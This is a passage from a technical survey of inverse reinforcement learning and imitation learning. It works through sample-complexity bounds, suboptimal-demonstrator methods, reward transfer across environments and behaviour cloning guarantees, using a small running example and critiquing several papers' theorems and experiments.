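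The feasible set is hard to learn here because the linear structure does not restrict the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, the algorithm in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* estimates the feasible set from a number of episodes that doesn't depend on S.

The paper's algorithm for the gap, CATY-IRL (CompATibility for IRL), is not an offline method. It takes a fixed set of demonstrations, but it explores the environment itself. It works in three steps:

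1. It explores in a way that will allow it to plan well for any reward it may receive later.
2. Given a reward, it averages that reward over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's return, and plans with the exploration data to estimate the best possible return.
3. It subtracts one from the other and compares the difference with the threshold.

In a linear MDP, exploration takes on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and the number of demonstrations needed is on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε². Neither number depends on S. Without features, exploration takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and a matching lower bound shows that any algorithm that must score every possible reward can improve on this by at most logarithmic factors.

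For H = 10, d = 20 and ε = 1, the linear bound is about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With five actions, the bound without features exceeds this when there are more than about 90 states. The paper contains no experiments, and Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear MDPs are too strong an assumption for many real problems.

### Scoring a reward from fixed data

An offline learner may be unable to estimate the gap at all, for the same reason it can't recover the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* proves this with a counterexample much like the running example.

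The paper therefore defines a best and a worst gap, which are the smallest and largest gaps over all environments that agree with the behaviour policy's data. In the example with expert-only data, any c up to 1 has a best gap of 0, which occurs if R always leads to y. The worst gap is max(0, c), which occurs if R always leads to x. For the true reward, the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Rewards with a worst gap of 0 form the sub-feasible set, and those with a best gap of 0 form the super-feasible set. (The paper prints the inclusions between these sets in reverse.)

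A positive threshold weakens the earlier negative result about deterministic experts, which was that expert-only data could certify a reward only if it gave the expert's action the highest immediate reward. If the user accepts a worst-case gap of up to 0.3, the true reward with c = 0.3 now passes. But it would also pass if q were 0.2, in which case the expert would actually be losing 0.1.

The threshold Δ limits how much reward the expert can appear to give up. If an untried action leads to the same next states as the expert's action, and the expert visits the state with probability ρ, switching to the untried action there would gain ρ times the difference in immediate reward. That difference can therefore be at most Δ/ρ for any reward that passes.

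CATY-OFF-IRL, the offline algorithm, estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations and estimates the transition probabilities from the behaviour policy's trajectories. It then plans backwards from the last step twice. When a combination of state, action and step is missing from the data, it assumes the most valuable next state in one pass and the least valuable in the other. Subtracting the expert's return from the two results estimates the worst and best gaps. The algorithm requires a table of states, and its computing time grows as HS²A.

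The table gives how much data is enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for both estimates to be within ε. As before, ρ_b is the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits any combination.

| Rewards to score | Demonstrations | Behaviour trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | H²/ε² | H⁵/(ρ_b ε²) |
| Every possible reward | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S/(ρ_b ε²) |

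The behaviour policy must also supply enough trajectories to include every combination it visits. The factor H⁴/ρ_b comes from the rarest combination, as in IRLO's bound for d∞. It is multiplied by S when scoring every reward and by H when scoring only one, because the algorithm then splits the data into H parts so that each step has its own sample. With ten steps, 20 states, five actions, even coverage (ρ_b = 0.01) and ε = 1, the bounds are 10 million trajectories for one reward and 20 million for all rewards.

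Grading rewards this way requires far fewer demonstrations. The proof for the online algorithm, which estimates the expert's return in the same way, gives 2H² ln(4/δ)/ε² demonstrations for a single reward, or about 880 when H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. This number does not depend on how rare some of the states on the expert's path are.

*Reward Compatibility* lists as an advantage that the behaviour policy no longer has to cover the expert's path, but this doesn't quite follow from its definitions. Suppose the behaviour policy always plays R at s and c = 0.3. Its data then don't show where L leads. If L led to y, the expert would earn 0 and R followed by L would earn 0.8, so the worst gap is 0.8 under the paper's definition. The proof and the algorithm both treat the expert's return as fixed. The algorithm takes this return, 1, from the demonstrations and computes a worst gap of 0, however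 much data it has. Its answer is arguably better, because the real environment is always among the candidates, so the true gap still lies within the range it reports. But the theorem as stated needs the assumption that the behaviour policy covers the expert's path.

The bound also doesn't extend to linear MDPs, because it relies on a list of visited combinations, and most combinations never occur in a very large state space. Lazzati and colleagues left defining a suitable notion of coverage for that case to later work.

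### Learning from people who are known to be imperfect

The gap also lets us use demonstrators who are not optimal. If we know only that the expert who plays L twice loses at most 0.1, the condition c ≤ 0.5 loosens to c ≤ 0.6. *Reward Compatibility* handles the more general case where the loss lies between two known limits, and scores a reward by how far its gap falls outside them. The amount of data needed stays the same because the learner still estimates the same returns.

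Earlier work handled imperfect demonstrators differently. According to the review in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, likelihood-based methods treat imperfection as noise, and some estimate how noisy each person is. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues used failed demonstrations to make the reward less ambiguous. T-REX (2019) learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked, and D-REX (2020) produces its own ranking by perturbing a policy copied from the demonstrations. The theory behind these two methods guarantees improvement over the demonstrators, but not recovery of the rewards that make the best policy optimal. In 2024, Poiani and colleagues showed that data from suboptimal experts can shrink the feasible set if an optimal expert is also available.

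In the example, suppose that the true c is 0.45 and that an imperfect demonstrator, who plays R and then L, loses at most 0.1. This demonstrator earns c + 0.5, so either R is the better choice or 1 − (c + 0.5) is at most 0.1. In both cases, c ≥ 0.4. The optimal expert's demonstrations imply c ≤ 0.5, so if the other rewards are known, c must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The imperfect demonstrator also shows where R leads.

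*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, drops the optimal expert altogether. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure d_k and a declared bound ε_k on their loss. The method keeps every reward r for which some V meets the constraints of the linear program for a discounted MDP and keeps each person's duality gap within the declared bound:

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every k

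A single V is enough because the best possible return doesn't depend on who is demonstrating. As before, rewards are non-negative and sum to 1.

Even a very poor demonstrator can be informative. In the example, someone who plays L and then R earns 0, which is 1 less than an optimal policy earns. If we know that this shortfall is at most 1, then no policy can earn more than 1. Playing R and then L earns c + 0.5, so c must be at most 0.5, the same bound that the optimal expert's demonstrations imply.

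| Demonstrator | What we know about the loss | What follows for c |
|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 0 | c ≤ 0.5 |
| L, then L | at most 0.1 | c ≤ 0.6 |
| R, then L | at most 0.1 | c ≥ 0.4 |
| R, then L | at most 0.3 | c ≥ 0.2 |
| L, then R | at most 1 | c ≤ 0.5 |
| L, then R | at most 1.2 | c ≤ 0.7 |

### What quality and coverage guarantee

The paper proves two bounds on how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward that remains in the set. One depends on the quality of the demonstrators. It applies if some weighted mixture of them has an occupancy measure within L1 distance D of the optimal policy's. If the average of their declared bounds, with the same weights, is ε, then the optimal policy loses at most D + ε. The mixture loses at most ε, and switching from it to the optimal policy changes the return by at most D because no reward is larger than 1.

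The other bound applies even if every demonstrator is poor. The loss is at most δ if, for every reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ, some demonstrator can rule it out. The proof compares such a bad reward with a reference reward under which the optimal policy is optimal. The demonstrator's loss under the reference reward must be within δ of the declared bound, and the optimal policy's advantage over the demonstrator must be greater under the bad reward than under the reference. The demonstrator's loss under the bad reward is that advantage plus the optimal policy's own loss. The advantage is more than ε_k − δ and the optimal policy's loss is more than δ, so the total exceeds ε_k and the constraint excludes the bad reward.

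This argument depends on tight bounds. In the table, if the declared bound of the person who plays L and then R rises from 1 to 1.2, the limit on c moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees a new demonstrator will shrink the set. If the existing demonstrators have visited n state-action pairs and the new one spends a fraction α of its occupancy outside those pairs, a declared bound below α/n is enough. The proof uses the reward that gives 1/n to every visited pair and 0 to the rest. This reward makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one falls short of optimal by α/n. For 100 visited pairs and α = 0.3, the condition requires a bound below 0.003, which is demanding. However, the condition is only sufficient, and the threshold is small partly because rewards are required to sum to 1.

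Another version of the grid-world experiment with portals described earlier tested the effect of demonstrator quality. Each demonstrator previously knew one portal, but here demonstrator k knew k of the 20 portals, so demonstrator 20 was optimal.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
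| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The loss is measured for the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. The maximum-entropy baseline gains little from wider coverage because it fits the pooled data, in which most demonstrators ignore any given portal.

In these runs, the declared bound on every demonstrator's loss was 0.1, whatever the actual loss. Any reward whose largest entry is at most 0.1 then satisfies every constraint, since no two policies can differ in value by more than 0.1. The constraints can therefore exclude only rewards that put more than a tenth of the total on a single state-action pair. They still matter, because the rule for selecting one reward from the set tends to select such concentrated rewards. But the experiment doesn't show how much it would help to tighten the bounds.

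A second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. The researchers trained the model to score responses and measured how often it scored a fully correct response above a nearly correct one. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would achieve. Dummy calls outnumber correct ones in the pooled data, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour gives them higher scores.

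The theorems assume exact occupancy measures and transition probabilities. For finite data, the paper refers to Kim and colleagues' sample-size bounds for the occupancy measures.

### When the bound is wrong or unknown

Declaring too large a bound keeps the true reward in the set but also admits more alternatives, while a bound that is too small can exclude the true reward. If c is really 0.3, the person who plays R and then L loses 0.2. Declaring a bound of 0.1 for this person implies c ≥ 0.4, and adding the optimal expert's data leaves a narrow range, from 0.4 to 0.5, that excludes the true value. If this person is the only demonstrator and the learner assumes they are optimal, every remaining value of c is at least 0.5, so a planner may choose R and lose 0.2.

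The learner can't detect such mistakes from the constraints, because the linear program always has a solution. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies any set of bounds. Bounds that are too small shrink the set towards uninformative rewards. For instance, if the learner declares all the demonstrators in the table optimal, then L and R must have the same reward in x, although L is really better by 1.

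The guarantee based on quality does not help here. Its proof does not use the assumption that the declared bounds are correct, so the guarantee holds even when they are wrong. It ensures only that the optimal policy does well under every reward in the set, which is also true of a set containing only the constant reward.

*Reward Compatibility* suggests a larger classification threshold when the limits on the expert's loss are uncertain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* treats unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Measuring validation performance requires some outside measure of success, which may be missing in the problems where people turn to IRL. The paper leaves a more principled way of choosing the bounds to future work.

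A lower limit on someone's loss can rule out the uninformative rewards. If we know that the person who plays R and then L loses between 0.1 and 0.3, then c lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and no constant reward fits, including zero. The definition in *Reward Compatibility* allows lower limits, but these generally make the set of rewards that fit non-convex, so a linear program can't handle them.

A known difference between two demonstrators is easier to include, because it adds a single linear constraint. If the expert who plays L twice earns at least 0.1 more than the person who plays R and then L, c can be at most 0.4. This information is not always available either, because two demonstrators who each know a different portal may be equally good overall.

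## Whether a recovered reward still works in a different environment

In the running example, c = 0.1 and c = 0.4 both explain why the expert plays L when R leads to y with probability q = 0.5, since neither exceeds q. Now suppose that q falls to 0.2. R followed by L is worth 0.9 with c = 0.1 and 1.2 with c = 0.4, so L is still optimal under the first reward, but R is optimal under the second. More data from the original environment can't show which action is right.

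A copy of the expert's policy would keep playing L at any q. Planning with the recovered reward can adapt to a new q, but only if the reward is right about things that the original behaviour didn't reveal. (The transfer test for Offline ML-IRL reused a reward on the same robot, so it didn't test this.) Watching the expert at q = 0.2 would distinguish the two rewards, because c is at most 0.2 if the expert plays L there and at least 0.2 if the expert plays R.

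### What RLP guarantees in a new environment

Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee for RLP, their pessimistic algorithm, to a target environment with the same states and actions as the source but different transitions. All the data come from the source, so the guarantee depends on how well those data cover the states and actions a policy would visit in the target.

Let d_b be the occupancy measure of the behaviour policy in the source, and d′ that of the evaluation policy in the target. The evaluation policy is weakly transferable with coefficient C_w if

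d′(s, a) / d_b(s, a) ≤ C_w

for every state and action at every step. This is a concentrability coefficient that compares occupancies from two different environments. The transferability coefficient C_t is the smallest value this ratio can take if the learner may choose the source policy freely. Weak transferability therefore describes a dataset that already exists, and transferability describes the best data that exploring the source could yield.

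The table gives both coefficients for a source with q = 0.5. In the mixed data, the behaviour policy plays R at s one time in ten and otherwise follows the expert.

| Target | Policy to evaluate | C_w, expert-only data | C_w, mixed data | C_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | L, then L | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| q = 0.2 | R, then L | infinite | 10 | 1.3 |
| q = 0.8 | R, then L | infinite | 16 | 1.6 |

The coefficient of 16 comes from y, which the policy reaches 80% of the time in the target but which appears in only 5% of the recorded trajectories.

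RLP's error in the target is at most ε with high probability if the number of source episodes is of order

H⁴SA C_w log N / ε²,

plus a term that grows as 1/ε. For RLE, the online version of the algorithm, the order is HSA C_t (C_t + H³ log N) / ε², which Zhao and colleagues again prove only for extremely small ε. The squared coefficient matters only when C_t exceeds H³ log N, which is 20,000 for ten steps and log N = 20.

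The offline bound has a factor of A that RLP's original bound lacks, because the proof sums the ratios over all the pairs the evaluation policy visits, and there can be HSA of them. A deterministic policy visits at most HS pairs, so the factor of A disappears. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, C_w = 10, log N = 20 and ε = 1, this reduces the bound from 200 million episodes to 40 million.

RLP's pessimism carries over to the target environment because its reward stays below the exact one with high probability, whatever the target's transitions are. Planning with this reward in the target therefore loses little if the data cover some policy that is nearly optimal there. For c = 0.1 and q = 0.2, that policy is L followed by L, and expert demonstrations are enough. For c = 0.4, the best policy starts with R, so the dataset must include tries of R.

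The "exact" reward in this theorem is the one the reward mapping assigns to the user's V and G under the source transitions. With V(s) = V(x) = 1 and V(y) = 0, a margin of 0.4 for R gives c = 0.1, and a margin of 0.1 gives c = 0.4. The theorem applies equally to both rewards, although different actions are optimal under them in the target. If the true c is 0.1, a user who chose the margin of 0.1 loses 0.1 by playing R. If the true c is 0.4, a user who chose the margin of 0.4 loses 0.2 by playing L.

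The choice of V now matters too, for the same reason that a wrong anchor does when the transitions change. If V(x) is 0 and the margin for R stays at 0.1, L and R at s get rewards of 1 and 0.9, and nothing the agent does afterwards earns more than 0. In the source, this reward ranks policies exactly as c = 0.4 does. At q = 0.2, L is still optimal under this reward, whereas R is optimal under c = 0.4. Potential shaping in its original form avoids this problem because it adds the potential of the state that the agent actually reaches. A table of rewards for state-action pairs stores only the average over next states under the old transitions.

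Zhao and colleagues also discuss a target environment with its own expert. For this case they assume, following Metelli and colleagues' 2021 paper, that every reward that fits the source expert also fits the target expert. This assumption fails in the example if the expert still plays L at q = 0.2, because c = 0.4 fits only the source. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the assumption may hold only approximately, for environments that are very close.

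### Demonstrations from several environments

After one environment, only the shaping of a softmax expert's reward remains unknown, and a second environment can remove that ambiguity. In the example with tenfold rewards, let c be the amount by which R's immediate reward exceeds L's. The log-odds of playing L at s are

ln(π(L|s) / π(R|s)) = −c + q(V(x) − V(y)).

At q = 0.5 the expert plays L 84% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.65. This is one equation with two unknowns, c and the gap between x and y. The true values, c = 3 and a gap of 9.3, satisfy it, but so do c = 0 and a gap of 3.3. At q = 0.2 the same expert plays L only 24% of the time, with log-odds of −1.14. Dividing the difference in log-odds, 2.79, by the difference in q, 0.3, gives a gap of 9.3, so c must be 3. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to all the rewards at one step, which doesn't affect any choice.

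The general condition concerns discounted MDPs. After one environment, the rewards that fit differ from the true one by V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) for an arbitrary V. These differences form a space of dimension S that depends on P. With two environments, only the differences that belong to both spaces remain possible. Constant rewards always belong to both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Rolland and colleagues with the condition under which nothing else does:

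rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2S − 1.

The matrix E − γP has SA rows and S columns and maps V to the difference above. When the condition holds, two softmax experts with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant.

In earlier work, the same two researchers proved that a reward transfers exactly to every environment in even an arbitrarily small region around some transition law only if the reward is known up to a constant.

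### How different the environments have to be

In the example, any two different values of q determine both unknowns if the choice probabilities are known exactly. With finite data, the estimated gap is less precise when the two values of q are closer together. Given 1,000 demonstrations at q = 0.5 and 1,000 at q = 0.2, its standard error is about 0.4. If the second environment has q = 0.49, the standard error rises to about 12, more than the gap itself, because the learner divides the difference in log-odds by 0.01 rather than 0.3.

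Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same point with a two-state problem in which the true reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. In one source environment, actions don't affect where the agent goes. The other is the same, except that one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by β. The rank condition holds for every β above 0. But when β is small, both experts are nearly optimal for the negative of the true reward, because their actions make almost no difference.

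In a new environment, state 1 is permanent, and an agent in state 0 can choose to stay or to leave. A planner that uses the negated reward mostly stays in state 0 and loses 4.81 out of about 16.2, counting the entropy bonus. (The definition as printed has the choice in state 1 instead, but that version gives a loss of only about 1.1.)

They therefore call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward in each of them. They measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between their spaces of shaping terms. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each further angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants, and the rank condition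 holds exactly when the second angle is positive.

The three-state example has only one nonzero angle. It is 11.4° between q = 0.5 and q = 0.2, and 0.36° between q = 0.5 and q = 0.49.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if two source environments differ enough, meaning the second of these angles between them is large enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal transfers to any environment. They also prove that a reward learned in a single source environment transfers to a target environment if the two are similar enough, meaning the largest angle between them is small enough.

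They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which all K experts are within ε̂ of optimal. It takes on the order of K²/ε̂² steps and assumes a reliable reinforcement learning method for each environment, which a learner with only recorded transitions doesn't have.

### Choosing the environments in advance

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, a learner who can choose among them should pick the most informative ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this choice for a finite set of candidate environments with known transitions. In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment and receives m trajectories from a softmax expert. The main algorithm uses the demonstrations collected so far to choose the next environment, while the offline variant fixes the whole sequence of environments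 before the expert gives any demonstrations.

Both versions use an information matrix I_P(θ) for each environment P, where θ holds the weights of a reward that is linear in known features. For a direction v in the space of weights, vᵀI_P(θ)v measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a change of the reward along v. It is zero for shaping. The matrix depends on the unknown reward, so the offline variant evaluates it at θ = 0, where a softmax expert acts uniformly at random. That requires only the transitions. After k choices, the learner computes

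M_k = ε₀Π + I_{P₁}(0) + … + I_{P_k}(0)

and picks the environment P that maximises the trace of M_k^(−1/2) I_P(0) M_k^(−1/2). Here Π projects onto the directions that at least one candidate can identify. The rule favours environments that are informative where the previous choices were not. Two alternatives replace the trace with the largest eigenvalue or with a log-determinant.

The constant ε₀ keeps the early steps stable, but the theorem sets it to a large value, ηH²B², where η is the expert's inverse temperature and B bounds the length of the feature vectors. In the three-state example, suppose there is one feature per state-action pair and the candidates are q = 0.5 and q = 0.2. With this value of ε₀, the trace rule picks q = 0.5 for the first 72 rounds, although one environment alone can never separate c from the gap. With ε₀ = 0.01η, it switches to q = 0.2 in the second round.

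Theorem E.1 bounds how much information any candidate could still add after n rounds, relative to what the learner has collected. Together with a lemma on estimation error, and if m isn't too large, it limits the loss in every candidate environment to the order of

exp(2ηBB_θH(H + 1)) · d\*d_U / (nm),

up to logarithms. B_θ bounds the length of the expert's weight vector, d_U is the number of identifiable directions, and d\* is an effective dimension that equals d_U/η when transitions are deterministic. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is linear in the features, and a softmax expert whose temperature the learner knows. It also requires enough rounds to collect a minimum of information in every identifiable direction.

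The method is attractive because the number of candidates doesn't appear in its rate. However, it chooses without an estimate of the reward, using the information at θ = 0, and the exponential factor bounds how much this can differ from the information at the true reward. For the original rewards in the three-state example and η = 1, the factor is about 280,000. In the paper's experiments, with H = 100, η = 20 and both bounds set to 1, the exponent is 404,000, so the theorem supports no practical claim about them. The corresponding rate for the main algorithm doesn't contain this factor, because that algorithm evaluates the information at its current estimate of the reward.

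The first experiments used random MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten candidate environments. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

| Choice of environments | Evenly diverse candidates | Unevenly diverse candidates |
|---|---|---|
| During collection, log-determinant | 2.86 | 12.63 |
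| In advance, trace | 3.14 | 12.64 |
| In advance, log-determinant | 3.13 | 13.54 |
| In advance, largest eigenvalue | 3.14 | 15.14 |
| Each candidate in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the candidates were unevenly diverse, choosing in advance by the trace rule did as well on new environments as choosing during collection, and its loss was 35% lower than that of cycling through the candidates. But on the candidates themselves, its loss was about twice that of the best methods. When the candidates were evenly diverse, cycling did as well as choosing in advance. The search that built the evenly diverse sets was meant to produce a second principal angle of 45° between pairs, but the average was under 2°, so this comparison doesn't test candidates that differ as strongly as intended.

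In the second experiment, which used sets of up to 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, the offline variant did worse than cycling through the mazes in turn. This is probably because it relies on the information at θ = 0, where the expert would walk at random, and that is misleading when the real expert heads for a goal. The adaptive rule, which chooses mazes during collection, needed only 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that none of the reachable cells is better than the others.

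### When the environments are given

Even the offline variant chooses where the expert will act, which a learner with an existing dataset can't do. In the three-state example, a deterministic expert plays L exactly when c is at most q (ignoring ties). A learner who can set q can therefore search for c by bisection, and seven demonstrations narrow its range from an interval of length 1 (0 to 1) to one shorter than 0.01. A dataset recorded at q = 0.2 and q = 0.5 shows only whether c is below 0.2, between the two values or above 0.5, however many trajectories it contains.

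Part of the analysis in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still applies to such a dataset, because its lemmas on estimation error don't assume any rule for choosing environments. Once the data contain enough information in every identifiable direction, the loss in a target environment P is at most g(P) times an error term of order d\*/m. The factor g(P) is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions, of the information that matters in P to the information already collected. A learner can estimate it from the transitions and the fitted reward. The required minimum of information is very conservative, since it grows as the fourth power of the horizon, so in practice g(P) is better for comparing target environments than for certifying one.

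The same dataset can give precise predictions for one target environment and imprecise ones for another. With 1,000 demonstrations at each of q = 0.5 and q = 0.49, the standard error of the predicted log-odds of L is 0.06 at q = 0.495 but 3.5 at q = 0.2.

When the target is outside the dataset, error also comes from directions of the reward that matter in the target but that no recorded environment identifies. More demonstrations from the recorded environments can't reduce this error. Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations at q = 0.5 and none elsewhere. The paper's fitting procedure starts from a reward of zero and moves only in identifiable directions, so it ends with c = 0.44 instead of 3 and a gap of 4.2 instead of 9.3. This reward reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.2 it predicts that the expert plays L 60% of the time, when the true figure is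 24%.

With only one source environment, this error is at most proportional to the squared sine of the largest principal angle between source and target, provided that the angle isn't too large. Whether the angle is zero depends only on the transitions, so a learner who knows them can check this before relying on the reward. If the check fails, the learner needs a demonstration from a different environment or an assumption about the reward, such as a known anchor action.

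These results require known transitions and a softmax expert, so they don't cover deterministic experts. RLP's transfer theorem allows unknown source transitions and either kind of expert, but the user must still choose among the feasible rewards. According to the paper's review of related work, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove finite-sample guarantees for transferring a reward recovered from a softmax expert from one source environment to one given target, if the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target.

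## Matching the expert's performance without recovering a reward

An agent may not need a reward if it will act in the same environment as the expert and only has to match the expert's performance. In the running example, a learner who has seen the expert play L twice can do the same and earn 1, without knowing c or where R leads. Behaviour cloning extends this to larger problems by using supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state.

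### What copying costs

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, bound the return that a cloned policy loses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expert is deterministic, and the learner has N expert trajectories. It copies the recorded action in every state it has seen at a given step and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. Its expected loss is then at most of order

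min{H, SH²/N}.

The agent does exactly what the expert would do until it reaches a state that no demonstration shows at that step. If the expert visits a state at a given step with probability p, all N trajectories miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the agent's chance of reaching an unseen state. This is never more than 1/(eN), because the agent is unlikely to reach a state that is likely to be missing from the data. Over S states and H steps, the chance of reaching an unseen state is at most SH/(eN), and an agent that reaches one loses at most H in reward.

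With H = 10, S = 20 and a tolerated loss of 1, SH² gives 2,000 trajectories, which the factor 1/e reduces to about 740. In the worst case, no learner can improve on the order of this bound. In an unfamiliar state, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads, and the proof uses environments where a wrong guess spoils much of the rest of the episode. The lower bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches.

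RLP's bound of 400,000 expert-only episodes for the same H and S isn't comparable with cloning's, because Zhao and colleagues require accurate rewards for every value function and margin a user might supply, while cloning only has to learn one action per state and step.

### How the length of the task matters

The factor H² suggests that cloning copes badly with long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this depends on how much the expert's policy can vary between steps. Their learner has a class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic and total rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss after n trajectories is at most

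8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The table applies this to 20 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, with R = H and a tolerated loss of a tenth of H.

| Steps | Expert's action in a given state | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The same at every step | 2,900 |
| 10 | May change from step to step | 26,000 |
| 100 | The same at every step | 2,900 |
| 100 | May change from step to step | 258,000 |

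The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues applies to experts whose action in a given state may change from step to step, and for them the H² factor remains. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, a single visit to that state shows what to do there at any step.

Foster and colleagues get this improvement by directly bounding the chance of any mistake in an episode. Older analyses bounded that chance by multiplying the average error per step by H. An episode with a mistake loses at most R, however many mistakes follow. They also prove that a loss of order H/n is unavoidable in general, even if the learner knows the transitions or can query the expert.

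For an expert who randomises, the loss may shrink only as 1/√n. Rajaraman and colleagues found a loss of order SH² ln N / N for such experts too, but their bound is on the loss averaged over datasets. Suppose the expert picks the better of two actions 80% of the time. After 100 observations, a clone will typically pick it between 76% and 84% of the time, so it may do slightly better or slightly worse than the expert. These errors cancel when averaged over datasets, but not for a learner with only one dataset.

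All of this assumes that Π contains the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give examples where it doesn't. Some policy in Π comes within ε² of the expert, measured by the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectories (which ranges from 0 to 2), but cloning returns one whose error is of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Another estimator avoids this growth with H but is computationally impractical, and they prove that no method that only adds up a loss for each step can avoid it.

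*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* reports that losses on a simulated walking robot don't grow with the horizon. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that in continuous control, some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable in general, because fitting the demonstrations well guarantees the clone's accuracy only near the expert's trajectories.

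### MILO: using other people's data to stay on course

A clone that drifts off the expert's path has no demonstration of how to return. Recordings of less skilled behaviour may show which actions lead back. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, use such recordings in a method called MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data). It works in three steps:

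1. It fits a model of the transitions to the behaviour policy's data.
2. It adds a penalty of H · min(σ, 2) to the cost of each state-action pair, where σ bounds the L1 error of the model there.
3. It looks for a policy that matches the expert. For any policy, it finds the cost function in a class F that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert's data, and it picks the policy for which this worst comparison, penalty included, is best.

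With high probability, the loss is at most

8H² · (expert's average of min(σ, 1)) + 2H √(ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n_e)),

where n_e is the number of independently sampled expert state-action pairs. The first term involves the model's error only where the expert goes. In a finite MDP it is of order H²√(CS²A/n_o), where n_o is the number of other transitions and C is the largest ratio between the expert's visits and those in the behaviour data. The behaviour policy can therefore be poor, as long as it sometimes does what the expert does.

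For H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, C = 10 and a tolerated loss of 1, the two terms require about 200 million other transitions and 10,000 expert pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Chang and colleagues argue that their bound improves on cloning because its expert term grows with H, while the cloning bound they cite grows with H². Foster and colleagues later gave a tighter cloning bound. By the same rough count, it requires about 320 trajectories, or 3,200 pairs, for a deterministic expert with one rule for all steps. At a tolerated loss of 0.1, the bounds require 32,000 expert pairs for cloning and a million for MILO. The theorems therefore don't show that MILO needs fewer demonstrations when a clone can represent the expert.

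MILO looks much better in the experiments. Chang and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots, with a million recorded transitions for each. The scores are fractions of the expert's return, averaged over five seeds.

| Robot | Behaviour policy | MILO | MILO, behaviour policy about half as good | MILO, random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
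| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With the original data, MILO beat ValueDICE and cloning on every robot, whether cloning used the expert data alone or both datasets. Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse. The drop on HalfCheetah, from 0.96 to 0.01, shows how strongly performance depends on coverage.

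To make the test hard for cloning, Chang and colleagues supplied only a few scattered state-action pairs, 100 for Humanoid. They note that one full expert trajectory is enough to clone these experts well. With 100 pairs, the second term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once ln(2|F|/δ) passes 50, so the theorem probably doesn't explain the result. With one trajectory's worth of pairs, MILO reached the expert's level on Walker2d and Humanoid too.

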